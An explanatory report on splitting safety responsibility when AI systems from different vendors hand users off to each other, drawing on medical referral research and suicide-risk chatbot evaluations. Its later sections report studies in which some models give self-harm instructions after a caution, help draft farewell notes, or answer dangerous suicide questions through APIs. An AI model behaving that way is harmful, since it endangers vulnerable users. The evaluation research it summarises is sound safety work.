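# Dividing safety responsibility when AI systems from different vendors hand off users

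## What happens when one AI system hands a user to another

A handoff happens when one system or service passes a user, or a user's task, to another. Handoffs existed long before AI: a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist, and a bank clerk puts a caller through to the fraud team. Now a general AI assistant that has no good answer to a question may pass the user to a chatbot, an app or a booking service that another company runs. The system that passes the user on is the sending system, and the one meant to take over is the receiving system. The company that supplies a system is its vendor, and the organisation that puts it into use under its own authority is its deployer. These are sometimes separate, as when a clinic offers its patients a chatbot bought from another company.

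A company that runs both systems can find and fix a bad handoff by itself, but when two companies are involved, each sees only its own half. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, warns that limited transparency in systems of several AI agents, combined with errors that cascade from one agent to the next, can make it harder to establish who was responsible.

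### Four kinds of handoff

Handoffs differ in what the user sees and in who stays involved afterwards. The simplest is signposting, in which the sending system gives the user a name, a number or a link and leaves the rest to her. ChatGPT does this when it gives an American user who writes about suicide the number of the national crisis line, 988. The user knows she has to go elsewhere. OpenAI, the vendor, plays no part in the call, and the person who answers has not read the chat. The user also may not call at all, a problem medicine has studied for decades under the name of lost referrals.

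In a call behind the scenes, the user stays with one assistant, which sends a request to another vendor's system and works the result into its own reply. Apple's rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, is a current example. Lovejoy (2026) reported the feature in July from a test version of iOS 27, the iPhone's operating system, in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*. Apple released iOS 27 in mid-September (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*), and by November a test version of iOS 27.3 let developers begin connecting their apps (Hardy, 2026, *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*). Because the user asks Siri and gets her answer from Siri, a mistake that began in someone else's app will look to her like Apple's.

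When one company's AI product runs on another company's model, it can look like one system calling another behind the scenes, but the two arrangements are better treated separately. For example, 9to5Mac reported in spring 2026 that Apple had struck a deal to power some Siri features with Gemini, Google's family of AI models. That deal involves two companies but arguably only one system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treats an organisation and the vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying a single agent. Nothing passes from one agent to another, so questions about fault between the two companies concern a supplier relationship.

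A transfer of the conversation changes which system answers the user. The Siri app in iOS 27 opens with Siri AI, but a user can press and hold the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose ChatGPT instead, as Mendes (2026) described during testing in June in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. Siri can also suggest sending a question to ChatGPT when it cannot handle the question itself, according to MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026). In both cases the user can see that another company's system is about to answer, and the conversation stays inside Apple's app. A transfer to a separate app or website takes the conversation out of Apple's app. If the user replaces her assistant outright, there is no handoff. In September, AppleInsider found code that points to such an option (*Siri is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT*,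 2026).

Reid and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean a language model with software around it that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. In a delegation, one such agent gives a job to an outside agent, which does the work in its own way and reports back, so the user may never deal with the outside agent directly. The nearest thing to a consumer example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves and give open-ended requests. Reid and colleagues report that such consumer agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. If the company also uses an agent for customer service, the two agents deal with each other and the customer may read only the result.

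Delegation between different companies' AI agents is still new. In mid-2026, the Gradient Institute consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and AI start-ups and found that organisations rarely connect their agents deliberately to those of other organisations. Customer-facing agents mostly do narrow jobs, such as extracting data from documents or using a handbook to answer questions.

### What the two protocols carry

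Vendors can build each connection by hand or use an open protocol, a published set of rules for the messages systems exchange. Since August 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation has housed both of the protocols that matter most here.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to servers that offer it tools, data and prompts, so it suits handoffs in which one system calls another behind the scenes. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. The application, called the host, sends a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the server returns a structured result. In the version of 28 July 2026, the protocol no longer keeps a session open between requests, so each request carries the protocol version and the name and capabilities of the software that sent it. If a tool needs the user's confirmation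 midway, the server returns a result marked as needing input, and the host's software repeats the request with the answer attached. The host determines what a server learns about the user. Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host and a server receives only the context it needs. The Model Context Protocol's documentation (2025) also requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before exposing a user's data to a server. These privacy rules are sensible, but they leave the host's developers to work out which facts a sleep service or a pharmacy service needs, and how to ask the user for permission to share them.

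The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one AI agent delegate work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 dates from March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An agent card is a public file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state. A message carries text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the sender can see its card and the task's progress but not its tools, memory or plan. Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* tells developers that the remote agent likewise sees only what the sender puts in the request. A task can be submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, or it can pause because the remote agent needs more input or an authorization.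 The sender can follow it by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open or registering an address for notifications. But the receiving agent may answer a simple request with a single message and create no task, which leaves the sender nothing to follow.

A2A leaves much to the parties. When a task pauses for authorization, the sending side must obtain it, if necessary by pausing its own task too, until the chain of paused tasks reaches a person. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the current draft, which does not define how far the resulting authorization extends, how long it stays valid or how anyone revokes it. Forkast's *a2a agent to agent protocol* lists trust between agents and quality control over delegated work among the other problems A2A does not solve. Specialised fields can add their own rules through extensions. *Where A2A fits in the open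 agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of shopping, where one extension structures the checkout and another carries proof that the buyer authorized the payment. If an agent marks an extension as required, both sides must understand it before they can proceed. A health extension could in principle require a list of current medicines in the same way. The core protocol does not require one, so a free-text summary that omits the medicines is a valid message.

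### Five things that may pass separately

A handoff between two AI systems can transfer the user, the task, the context, the permissions and the responsibility, and it can transfer any one of these without the others.

Signposting means sending the user to another system without passing anything else along. When a system delegates instead, it hands over the task, and the user may never interact with the receiving system. The task can also change in the handoff. For example, a user's request to "find out why I can't sleep" might be passed on as "teach this person better sleep habits".

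Context is the information about the user and the task that the receiving system gets. Reid and colleagues illustrate how it gets lost with the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes on an accurate summary that lacks the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A structured form would have stopped the booking until someone filled in the two missing fields, and because the example takes place within one company, that company could readily require one. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between the agents, including withheld information. They find that some customer-service systems avoid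 the problem by passing the whole original context between agents. This is easy within a company, but between companies it conflicts with the principle that an outside server should receive only what it needs.

Permissions cover what the receiving system may read and do. A user who lets one company's assistant see her health history has not agreed to share it with the next company, and software with a valid login for her calendar may have no authority to cancel her appointments. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that even a typical MCP connection can involve authorization across several systems and organisations. According to *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, a page on the US government's health technology site, identity, authorization and delegation are still evolving in health care, and health systems and AI vendors may need agreements on how they establish,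 monitor and revoke trust.

Neither protocol transmits responsibility, meaning the duty to look after what happens to the user next. In A2A, the state "working" means that software has started on a task. It does not show that the company behind the software has agreed to take responsibility for the user. A task can also reach "completed" without leaving the user any better off.

### Three tiers of common rules

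How easily companies can close these gaps depends on the rules that already bind them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims pipeline, and can change whatever goes wrong. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules that they have agreed on or that a mediating party has set, as in a marketplace. Each governs its own agents and relies on the shared framework for the rest. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure with no central authority. They distrust each other by default, and the only common rules are standards that participants adopt voluntarily. Each tier adds risks to those of the tier before, so the Sydney booking error can occur in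 all three, but a single company has less power to fix it in each successive tier.

Reid and colleagues focus on agents that deal with other agents and do not assign consumer handoffs to a tier, but the right tier is fairly clear from their criterion. Where a platform owner sets terms for everyone who connects, as Apple can for the apps and chatbots inside Siri, the handoff is federated. Most other handoffs belong in the open tier, because the assistant points or passes the user to an outside service and the two companies may have no agreement with each other. A shared protocol does not change this much. Two companies that both use A2A have agreed on the form of their messages, but that does not settle who checks that the user arrived. A company may also be in the open tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues caution that a service built for human customers is dealing with an outside agent,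 under no common governance, as soon as one customer sends an agent in her place.

### The worked case

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells vendor A's general assistant that she has stopped taking her antidepressant and cannot sleep. The assistant passes her to vendor B's AI sleep coach with a summary that does not mention the antidepressant. The sleep coach later sends her to vendor C's booking agent to arrange an appointment. She never receives confirmation of an appointment and is hospitalized after a withdrawal reaction.

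Sleeplessness is a common symptom of antidepressant withdrawal, so the missing fact probably explained the complaint that B's system went on to treat. The first handoff transferred the user's conversation, and the second transferred her again and added a task, the booking. Only part of the context was passed on, and B's system could not forward a fact it had never received unless she repeated it herself. It is unclear what she had agreed to let each company see, or when B or C became responsible for her, if either did. The case falls in the open tier because no common rules bind the three vendors.

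Perhaps nobody chose the whole chain, either. Srinivasan describes the same structure on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, in which an agent from company X hands off to one from company Y, which calls one from company Z, and no human picked the combination. A deployer may not even know which agents further down took part. Afterwards, vendor A can say that it sent her to a service for exactly her complaint, vendor B that nobody mentioned a medicine, and vendor C that it received a routine request for an appointment. All three answers may be true. Checking them requires a record of what each system sent and received and a reliable way to identify the systems, but Srinivasan finds that exchanges between agents are typically opaque and unlogged.

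## How often people are lost between referral and care

Medical referral is a useful guide to handoffs between AI systems because one hospital group often holds the records of both the referring doctor and the receiving clinic, so researchers can count how many patients arrive. About a third of referrals ended in a recorded visit in one large American health system, and just over half did in another.

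### The five steps of a referral

*Mapping the literature on improving primary-to-secondary care referrals* (Björkman, Rejler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 studies of referrals from primary care doctors to specialists and divided the process into five steps: the doctor assesses the patient and decides to refer, the doctor sends information to the specialist, someone coordinates and tracks the referral, the appointment takes place, and the specialist reports back.

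The studies described problems at every step. Some doctors refer late and others refer defensively, often because the guidelines are unclear. Referral letters arrive incomplete. While a referral is pending, some referrals are lost and nobody checks whether the patient attended, because computer systems are disconnected and it is unclear who is accountable. Long waits for an appointment were a near-universal concern, and distance made them worse for rural patients. The specialist's report may then come late, lack details or never reach the referring doctor. *Improving the Effectiveness of Electronic Health Record-Based Referral Processes* (Esquivel, Sittig and colleagues, 2012) cites studies in which specialists gave no feedback on 15% to 45% of referrals.

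Each of these steps goes wrong in the worked case, from vendor A's choice of a sleep coach to the lack of a report back.

Björkman and colleagues mapped the problems but did not grade the studies behind them, so their review does not show at which step the most patients are lost. Counts from individual health systems give a better indication.

### Most losses come before the appointment

Erfani, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid*, examined 247,187 referrals to 39 clinics at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston during 2022. All came from within the same health system, Mass General Brigham. Of these referrals, 69.2% led to an appointment and 54.1% to a completed visit.

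That leaves 113,382 referrals without a completed visit. About two thirds of them, 76,114, never led to an appointment. The other 37,268 led to an appointment but not a completed visit. Patients who had an appointment completed it 78% of the time, so getting one was the bigger obstacle.

These figures probably overstate how many patients went without care. Erfani and colleagues could not see visits to doctors outside the system, or appointments that staff had booked without linking them to the referral. Both omissions lower the count of patients who received care, so 54.1% is a minimum. The data also did not include the time between referral and appointment, so they cannot show how many patients gave up because the wait was too long.

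An earlier study, *Closing the Referral Loop* (Patel, Schettini and colleagues, 2018), found a similar pattern with a lower completion rate. It examined 103,737 attempts to schedule referrals from a large primary care network to 20 specialties between July 2015 and June 2016. Only 34.8% led to a documented, completed appointment, and 38.9% had no appointment date. By that count, about 60% of the losses came before an appointment was scheduled. The two studies cover different health systems and count slightly different things, so the difference between 34.8% and the later study's 54.1% doesn't show that completion rates improved over time.

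Stanford's emergency department tried to improve the scheduling of its orthopaedic surgery referrals by telling schedulers which patients were urgent. Its doctors had been marking every referral urgent, so the schedulers couldn't tell whom to book first. In June 2022 the hospital introduced three tiers (immediate, urgent and routine). *Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients’ Follow-up* (Kling, Rose and colleagues, 2025) compared the same months before and after the change. Under the new system, urgent patients reached the clinic in a median of 7 days, compared with 12 for routine patients. But the share of patients who got an appointment rose only from 41.5% to 45.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

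| Study | Referrals | Had an appointment | Completed a visit | Share of losses with no appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 103,737 | 61.1% | 34.8% | about 60% |
| Erfani and colleagues | 247,187 | 69.2% | 54.1% | about 67% |
| Kling and colleagues, both periods | 856 | 43.5% | 38.1% | about 91% |

Not every referred patient who gets no appointment has been lost, though. Kling and colleagues give the schedulers' reasons why 39 of the 48 referred Black patients got no appointment. Schedulers could not reach 12 patients, recorded insurance problems for 8, and considered the referrals of 10 inappropriate. The other 9 patients declined. These reasons do not explain why Black patients had lower odds of an appointment than every other group, even after adjustment for insurance.

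Radiologists often recommend a next step, such as a repeat scan or a visit to a specialist, that someone else has to arrange. *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* (White, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) used medical records to check what happened after 593 such recommendations for patients of one primary care practice in Boston. For 75 of them, about one in eight (the paper's summary rounds this to one in seven), there was no sign that anyone had acted. In 43 of the 75, everyone involved had agreed on a plan, but nobody ordered or scheduled it. In another 26, there was no agreed plan. In the other 6, the patient had missed or cancelled an appointment.

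Most of the lapses were minor, but White and colleagues judged that 31 posed a significant risk, typically because the scan had suggested a new cancer. Almost half of malpractice claims over missed or delayed diagnosis in outpatient care involve a failure to follow up, according to *Closing the Loop*, a report from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement.

The practice in Boston was also a favourable setting for follow-up. All the patients had a primary care doctor, and the hospital gave its radiologists a separate field for recommendations. Recommendations in that field were followed up 88.6% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those elsewhere in the report. Follow-up was also more common when the radiologist and the doctor had communicated directly (93.6% compared with 84.8%). These are correlations, and radiologists may be more likely to contact the doctor directly about serious findings.

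Poor record-keeping can exaggerate how many people are lost. Odendaal, Lewin and colleagues (2020), in *Using a mHealth system to recall and refer existing clients*, studied community health workers in two South African sub-districts who used smartphones to refer people to local clinics. A clinic clerk marked the referral as successful when the person arrived, and any referral still open after 14 days counted as a failure. Clerks marked 485 of the 1,085 referrals (45%) as successful.

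Odendaal and colleagues also looked at requests that clinics sent through the same system, asking the workers to find patients and send them back. Only 8% of the failed requests ended with the clerk reporting that the patient had not come. In 66%, the clerk or the worker had stopped replying and the record stayed open. The clerks relied on busy nurses to tell them who had arrived, and one clerk said a nurse stopped doing so after an incident between them. Odendaal and colleagues therefore think the true success rates may have been higher for both requests and referrals.

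### What happens at an organisational boundary

The worked case involves three separate companies, but every referral in the Boston hospital study stayed within one organisation. Comparing patients by insurance partly tests the effect of adding an outside organisation. Medicaid is the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and Mass General Brigham runs its own Medicaid plan. Erfani and colleagues compared patients in that plan, and patients in outside Medicaid plans, with commercially insured patients. They adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, language, education, income and other illnesses.

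Patients in the system's own Medicaid plan had 0.78 times the odds of completing a referral that commercially insured patients had, and patients in outside plans had 0.57 times the odds. (Odds are the number of referrals completed for each one that is not.) In a group that would otherwise complete 54 of every 100 referrals, an odds ratio of 0.78 would mean about 48 completed, and 0.57 would mean about 40. For the scheduling step alone, the ratios were 0.92 and 0.61, so patients in outside plans were already far behind at that stage.

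This is suggestive, because both groups were going to the same clinics. But the outside organisation was the insurer, and the sender and receiver still belonged to one health system. Patients in outside plans may also have been more likely to see a doctor elsewhere, which the data would count as a loss. Results varied widely between clinics in the same hospital, where Medicaid patients' odds of getting an appointment ranged from 0.25 to 1.91 times those of commercially insured patients. Erfani and colleagues suspect that differences in how clinics sort referrals are part of the reason.

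The Stanford study shows more concretely how out-of-network insurance can stop a referral. Only 19 of 122 patients with out-of-network Medicaid got an appointment, compared with 41 of 103 whose Medicaid plan had a contract with the hospital. Before the redesign, the emergency department sent everyone to Stanford's own orthopaedic clinics, and the schedulers had no single way to check whether a patient's insurance would cover the visit. Patients who found out they weren't covered got no guidance on where else to go. Under the new process, an immediate referral that failed went back to a nurse in the emergency department, who looked for another clinic. Doctors marked only 11 referrals as immediate, however, and Kling and colleagues had no data on how often the nurse stepped in.

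Little research exists on referrals between separate institutions, as Regenstrief Institute's *Closing the referral loop* (2024) notes. The paper describes interviews about these referrals with primary care doctors and specialists, who complained about fax machines, record systems that cannot share information across health systems, and having to rely on patients to carry paperwork. Most of the completion rates above come from referrals within a single institution, which are probably easier to complete.

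### What closed-loop tracking changes

In a closed loop, the sender learns whether the patient attended and what the outcome was. For this to happen, the receiver has to report each change, such as a failed phone call, a booking or a completed visit, and someone has to act when the reports stop.

*Electronic health record closed-loop referral (“eReferral”) to a state tobacco quitline* (Zehner, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) describes a closed loop between two Wisconsin health systems and a quitline, a separate telephone service that helps people stop smoking. An alert prompts the clinician to offer the service. If the patient agrees, the clinic's software sends her contact details to the quitline, which tries to call her within 24 to 48 hours. The quitline then sends the outcome to her medical record and the clinician's inbox, including whether it reached her, whether she enrolled and whether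 it sent her medication.

In a randomized trial in two health systems, clinics with this electronic system referred 17.9% and 18.9% of their patients who smoked, compared with 3.8% and 5.2% at clinics that used fax. These figures count only referrals sent. The system also combined the reports back with a prompt and a built-in order form, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the reports from that of the other features. The health systems had help from the researchers, who helped negotiate the data-sharing agreements and paid the software costs. Even then, when staff rated whether they regularly received feedback on their referrals, the average rose only from 2.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale.

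The evidence is stronger for having the receiver contact the patient. MD Anderson (2013), a cancer centre in Texas, reported a comparison of clinics that connected smokers directly to a quitline with clinics that encouraged them to call it themselves (signposting). Of all identified smokers, 7.8% enrolled in treatment in the first group and 0.6% in the second. This is a thirteenfold difference, although more than nine in ten smokers in the first group still did not enroll. A clinic for children with developmental and behavioural problems saw a similar effect when it began taking families' details by phone instead of sending them a paper form. Its completion rate reached 85% within two months, according to *Improving Referral Adherence in a Developmental/Behavioral Clinic*, a before-and-after project.

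Following up with patients who are already overdue helps too, but less. *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up*, by Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues, reports a randomized trial among patients who were overdue for follow-up after an abnormal cancer screening test. Each of the 44 practices provided usual care, electronic reminders to doctors, reminders plus a letter and a phone call to the patient, or all of these plus a navigator who helped the patient through the process, according to the ASCO Post. Radiology Business reported that 31.4% of patients in the group with a navigator completed their follow-up within 120 days, compared with 22.9% under usual care, which left more than two thirds of the navigator group still overdue.

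Some tracking systems have much better results, with completion rates of up to 90% in *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*, a systematic review of follow-up for small growths in the lung. Systems that alerted clinicians to missed follow-ups seemed to do better than those that only kept a list. But the studies defined completion differently, and some used the tracking system's own definition. Completion without tracking ranged from 21% to 65%, which suggests that the studies were not measuring the same thing.

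Single-hospital projects are even harder to interpret. *Improving Referral and Continuity of Care Through Structured Outpatient Disposition Planning* (Abou Leila, 2026) describes a hospital in Saudi Arabia where each electronic referral prompted a call centre to phone the patient, usually within nine minutes. Of 15,891 referrals, 73.5% led to same-day care or a booked appointment, though patients may not have attended the appointments they booked. The hospital had previously recorded only about one such referral a week, so there was no earlier rate for comparison, and only about 10% of its clinicians used the new system.

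Closure rates can greatly overstate how many referred people get help. *Measures of Referral vs Receipt of Social Services* (Johnson, McPeek Hinz and colleagues, 2024) examined a North Carolina platform through which a health system refers patients to outside organisations for help with food, housing and bills. Staff could close a case whether or not the patient got anything. In late 2020 and early 2021, 99% of cases were closed, but only 65% of patients' cases ended in help. A year later, after much of the public funding had gone, 93% of cases were still being closed, but the share ending in help had dropped to 38%. Food was the only service that kept its funding, and its rate of help only fell from 76% to 71%.

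A referral platform also needs local organisations that use it to receive referrals. *Strengthening Perinatal Services Through Social Care* describes a health centre in New Britain that tried the same company's software for a year and found few local organisations on it. Its referrals often went unmet, so the centre went back to a free telephone directory service and its staff's own contacts. Stricter definitions of success at least make such problems visible. The protocol for an Ethiopian trial, *E-health supported referral for patients with breast abnormalities at primary healthcare facilities*, counts a referral as complete only if the patient starts a first test or treatment at the receiving institution and feedback reaches the sender within 60 days.

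Automatic tracking can also raise false alarms when it checks only the structured data in medical records, such as test results and appointments. White and colleagues first checked only that data, and 183 of the 593 recommendations appeared to be open. The doctors' notes showed that more than half of these, 108, were closed, often because the doctor had decided that the follow-up was unnecessary or had chosen a different one.

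### Which causes could recur between AI systems

The failure that seems most likely to recur is that everyone agrees to a step but nobody carries it out. The 43 radiology plans that were accepted but never scheduled closely resemble the unconfirmed booking in the worked case. That booking left the woman in a waiting period for which neither vendor B nor vendor C was clearly responsible.

Requests can also be sent where nobody can act on them. At Grady Health System in Atlanta, staff checked some queues of referrals for bowel examinations only irregularly, and many lacked access to the scheduling program. *Developing user-friendly ambulatory referrals* (Issac, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average time to schedule a screening colonoscopy fell from 422 days to 28 after a redesign, although the hospital also steered lower-risk patients to a stool test. An AI agent that sends a task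 to another vendor and never checks the task's status would create the same kind of unattended queue.

A chatbot may also send someone to a service she can't use because it doesn't operate in her country, doesn't accept people her age or requires a subscription she doesn't have, just as Stanford sent patients to clinics their insurance would not cover. The North Carolina gap between closed cases and actual help could recur too, because a task marked "completed" in A2A does not necessarily mean the person got help.

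The completion rates in this section should not be used as forecasts for AI handoffs, because scarce appointments, long journeys and insurance networks are mostly specific to medicine. An AI sleep coach can start talking with almost any number of users at once, so a transfer between two chatbots need not lose anyone to a waiting list. Software can also report a user's status more easily than a South African clerk who has to ask a nurse which patients came in.

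Handoffs to a human professional, however, still depend on a limited supply of appointments. Vendor A could have connected the woman to the sleep coach in seconds, but vendor C's agent needed a free slot in a clinic's calendar. If there was none, a faster booking agent would have helped her only if it also told someone that it had failed to book her.

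## What chatbots do when they send someone to outside help

Chatbots usually send users to another organisation by signposting, which means giving them its contact details and leaving them to get in touch. Researchers have studied this most closely for suicide risk, where the chatbot should point the user to a crisis line. Many studies have checked whether chatbots give the number, but few have checked whether users call it.

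### Why crisis referral gets the most study

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and others face lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot.

Crisis referral is also easy to test. A researcher can send a scripted message and check the reply for a working phone number, without data from the vendor or the crisis line. A referral to a sleep coach would be much harder to score because there is no single correct destination.

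Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that search engines have shown crisis numbers for over a decade. Their primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, compares this practice with clinical care, where a provider may connect the patient directly to the next service. They cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which these warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals.

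### Whether chatbots refer, and to the right place

The worst results come from a study published in August 2025, in which Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski tested 24 mental health chatbots and five general ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, they sent each chatbot increasingly alarming messages, from "I feel very depressed" to a statement that the user was about to take an overdose. They looked for a consistent response, a correct emergency number, advice to contact a specialist and a clear statement of the chatbot's limits. They rated no chatbot adequate, and Scienceline reports that 15 were marginal and 14 inadequate.

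Many chatbots referred the user to the wrong place. Most gave American hotline numbers by default, which may not work for a user in Poland. Even after the user had stated her location, only slightly more than half gave the right number.

*Between Help and Harm*, a 2026 paper by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, tested five models: xAI's Grok 4 Fast, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, and two small OpenAI models, GPT-5 nano and the older GPT-4o mini. The researchers took about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets, had each model reply to each message three times, and used an AI judge to score the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast.

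These averages look reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. When the message was about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies were harmful, compared with 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9% for GPT-4o mini, 1.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and at most 1.2% for GPT-5 nano. Many of Grok's bad replies opened with a caution or a suggestion to contact a professional and then gave instructions for the harmful act, so a test that checked only for a referral would have passed some of them.

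The scores also reflect how helpful the referral was. GPT-4o mini often said that it could not help and suggested a mental health professional, which typically earned a 3. GPT-5 nano often gave helpline numbers by region and scored higher. However, GPT-4o mini was also the judge. Its scores were within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the two human raters. Each test was a single message with no earlier conversation.

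VERA-MH, a benchmark from the mental health company Spring Health, tests longer conversations and rates the referral separately. One AI model plays 100 invented users with different levels of suicide risk. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, each up to 30 turns long. Another model rates the chatbot on five dimensions, including "Guides to Human Care". According to Bentley, Belli and colleagues in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the top rating for this dimension requires the chatbot to give specific and suitable crisis resources, encourage professional care and address whatever is stopping the user from seeking help. A chatbot that fails to offer crisis resources when the user needs them gets the lowest rating.

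Bentley and colleagues checked an earlier version of the benchmark against clinicians' ratings of 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. This suggests the ratings are reasonably reliable, although the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were.

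In May 2026, Belli and colleagues reported results for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4. They gave each model a grid of 20 numbers instead of one score, which they acknowledge makes comparison harder. The benchmark covers only the text of the reply, not pop-ups or anything a human team does outside the chat, so it cannot assess a handoff made through either.

The companies behind the models in both evaluations have since released newer ones. The most recent large test, which the nonprofit Transluce published in August 2026, covered dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Axios reports that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. But a model might urge the user to seek support and help her write a farewell note in the same reply. This is an improvement, since older models were more likely to produce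 the harmful content with no safety message, but a reply that includes a hotline number can still be unsafe.

Chatbots also still miss indirect signs of risk. The company Mpathic runs a benchmark with licensed clinicians. Its co-founder said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) that almost all models struggled with these signs and that advice tended to get worse in long conversations. Mpathic has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells consulting to the leading labs, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found the same weakness.

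### The same model in another company's product

A vendor's own app can have protections that are missing when another company builds on the same model. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues tested this with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. In March 2026, they sent each model 30 questions about suicide, 100 times through its consumer website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), the connection that other companies' software uses.

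For the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous to answer, the models answered directly 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% through the API. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Gemini was an exception overall, answering directly slightly more often on its website.

These figures are not referral rates, because a reply counted as direct if it answered the question, even if it also gave a hotline number. The API tests also used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer normally adds. Cantor and colleagues expect real products with such instructions to fall somewhere between the two sets of figures.

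Still, the study shows a problem for handoffs between vendors. In the worked case, vendor B might have built its sleep coach on the same model that vendor A uses. The woman could then move from an app with crisis safeguards to one without them, and no one could tell the difference from the model's name or vendor A's test results.

### What companies do beyond giving a number

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the published policies of six AI companies as of February 2026. Most provided crisis resources, but they differed in what else the chatbot did:

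- **Anthropic** ran a classifier that looked for signs of suicide or self-harm and triggered a crisis banner. It also had a partnership with IASP, the International Association for Suicide Prevention.
- **OpenAI** combined hotline details with empathetic replies and grounding exercises, which direct a distressed person's attention to her surroundings.
- **Google** redirected high-risk messages to crisis resources without continuing the conversation.
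- **Meta** supplied filters and banners for its Llama models, but left it to developers to turn them on.
- **xAI** shared crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently.
- **DeepSeek** had no public policy on the subject.

To Saltz and Leibowicz's knowledge, no company connected a user at risk of suicide directly to human support or alerted the police, though some sent human reviewers messages about an imminent threat. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might report threats against other people to the police, but that it did not report self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

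Ending the conversation after giving a phone number can leave the user alone at a bad moment. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues in which few of six leading models consistently kept the conversation open. They also cite a study by Judd and colleagues in which the open-source model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as the user showed more signs of risk, which is the opposite of what a warm handoff requires. Participants at Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop, who included staff from AI labs, considered the warm handoff a core and still largely unsolved design problem.

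### Whether users reach the help

A chatbot vendor usually can't tell whether a user called the number it gave, but it could count how many users tap a link. In the study reported in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, participants had a list of crisis services in an app. The researchers told them that the team might see which service they selected but not what they said to it. A tap does not show that someone answered, though, and the app does not record calls that users make from another phone.

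The most detailed recent evidence comes from Sona, a wellbeing chatbot whose own service called users. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied it with two groups of American adults recruited online. If a user reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire, the app showed crisis numbers and alerted a team of clinicians. The first clinician to take the case accepted it by marking the alert with an "eyes" emoji, then phoned the user. For the second group, the system also checked conversations for signs of risk, and clinicians could text users.

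| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Users screened | 624 | 650 |
| Users with an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time until the first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Users reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The clinicians responded quickly but failed to reach most of the users. They emailed crisis resources to the 56 people in the first group who had not answered the phone, and only two acknowledged the email. The tracking system prompted clinicians until they had documented every attempt, and all 365 alerts had complete records. As with the closed social-service cases in North Carolina, a complete record did not mean the person had received help.

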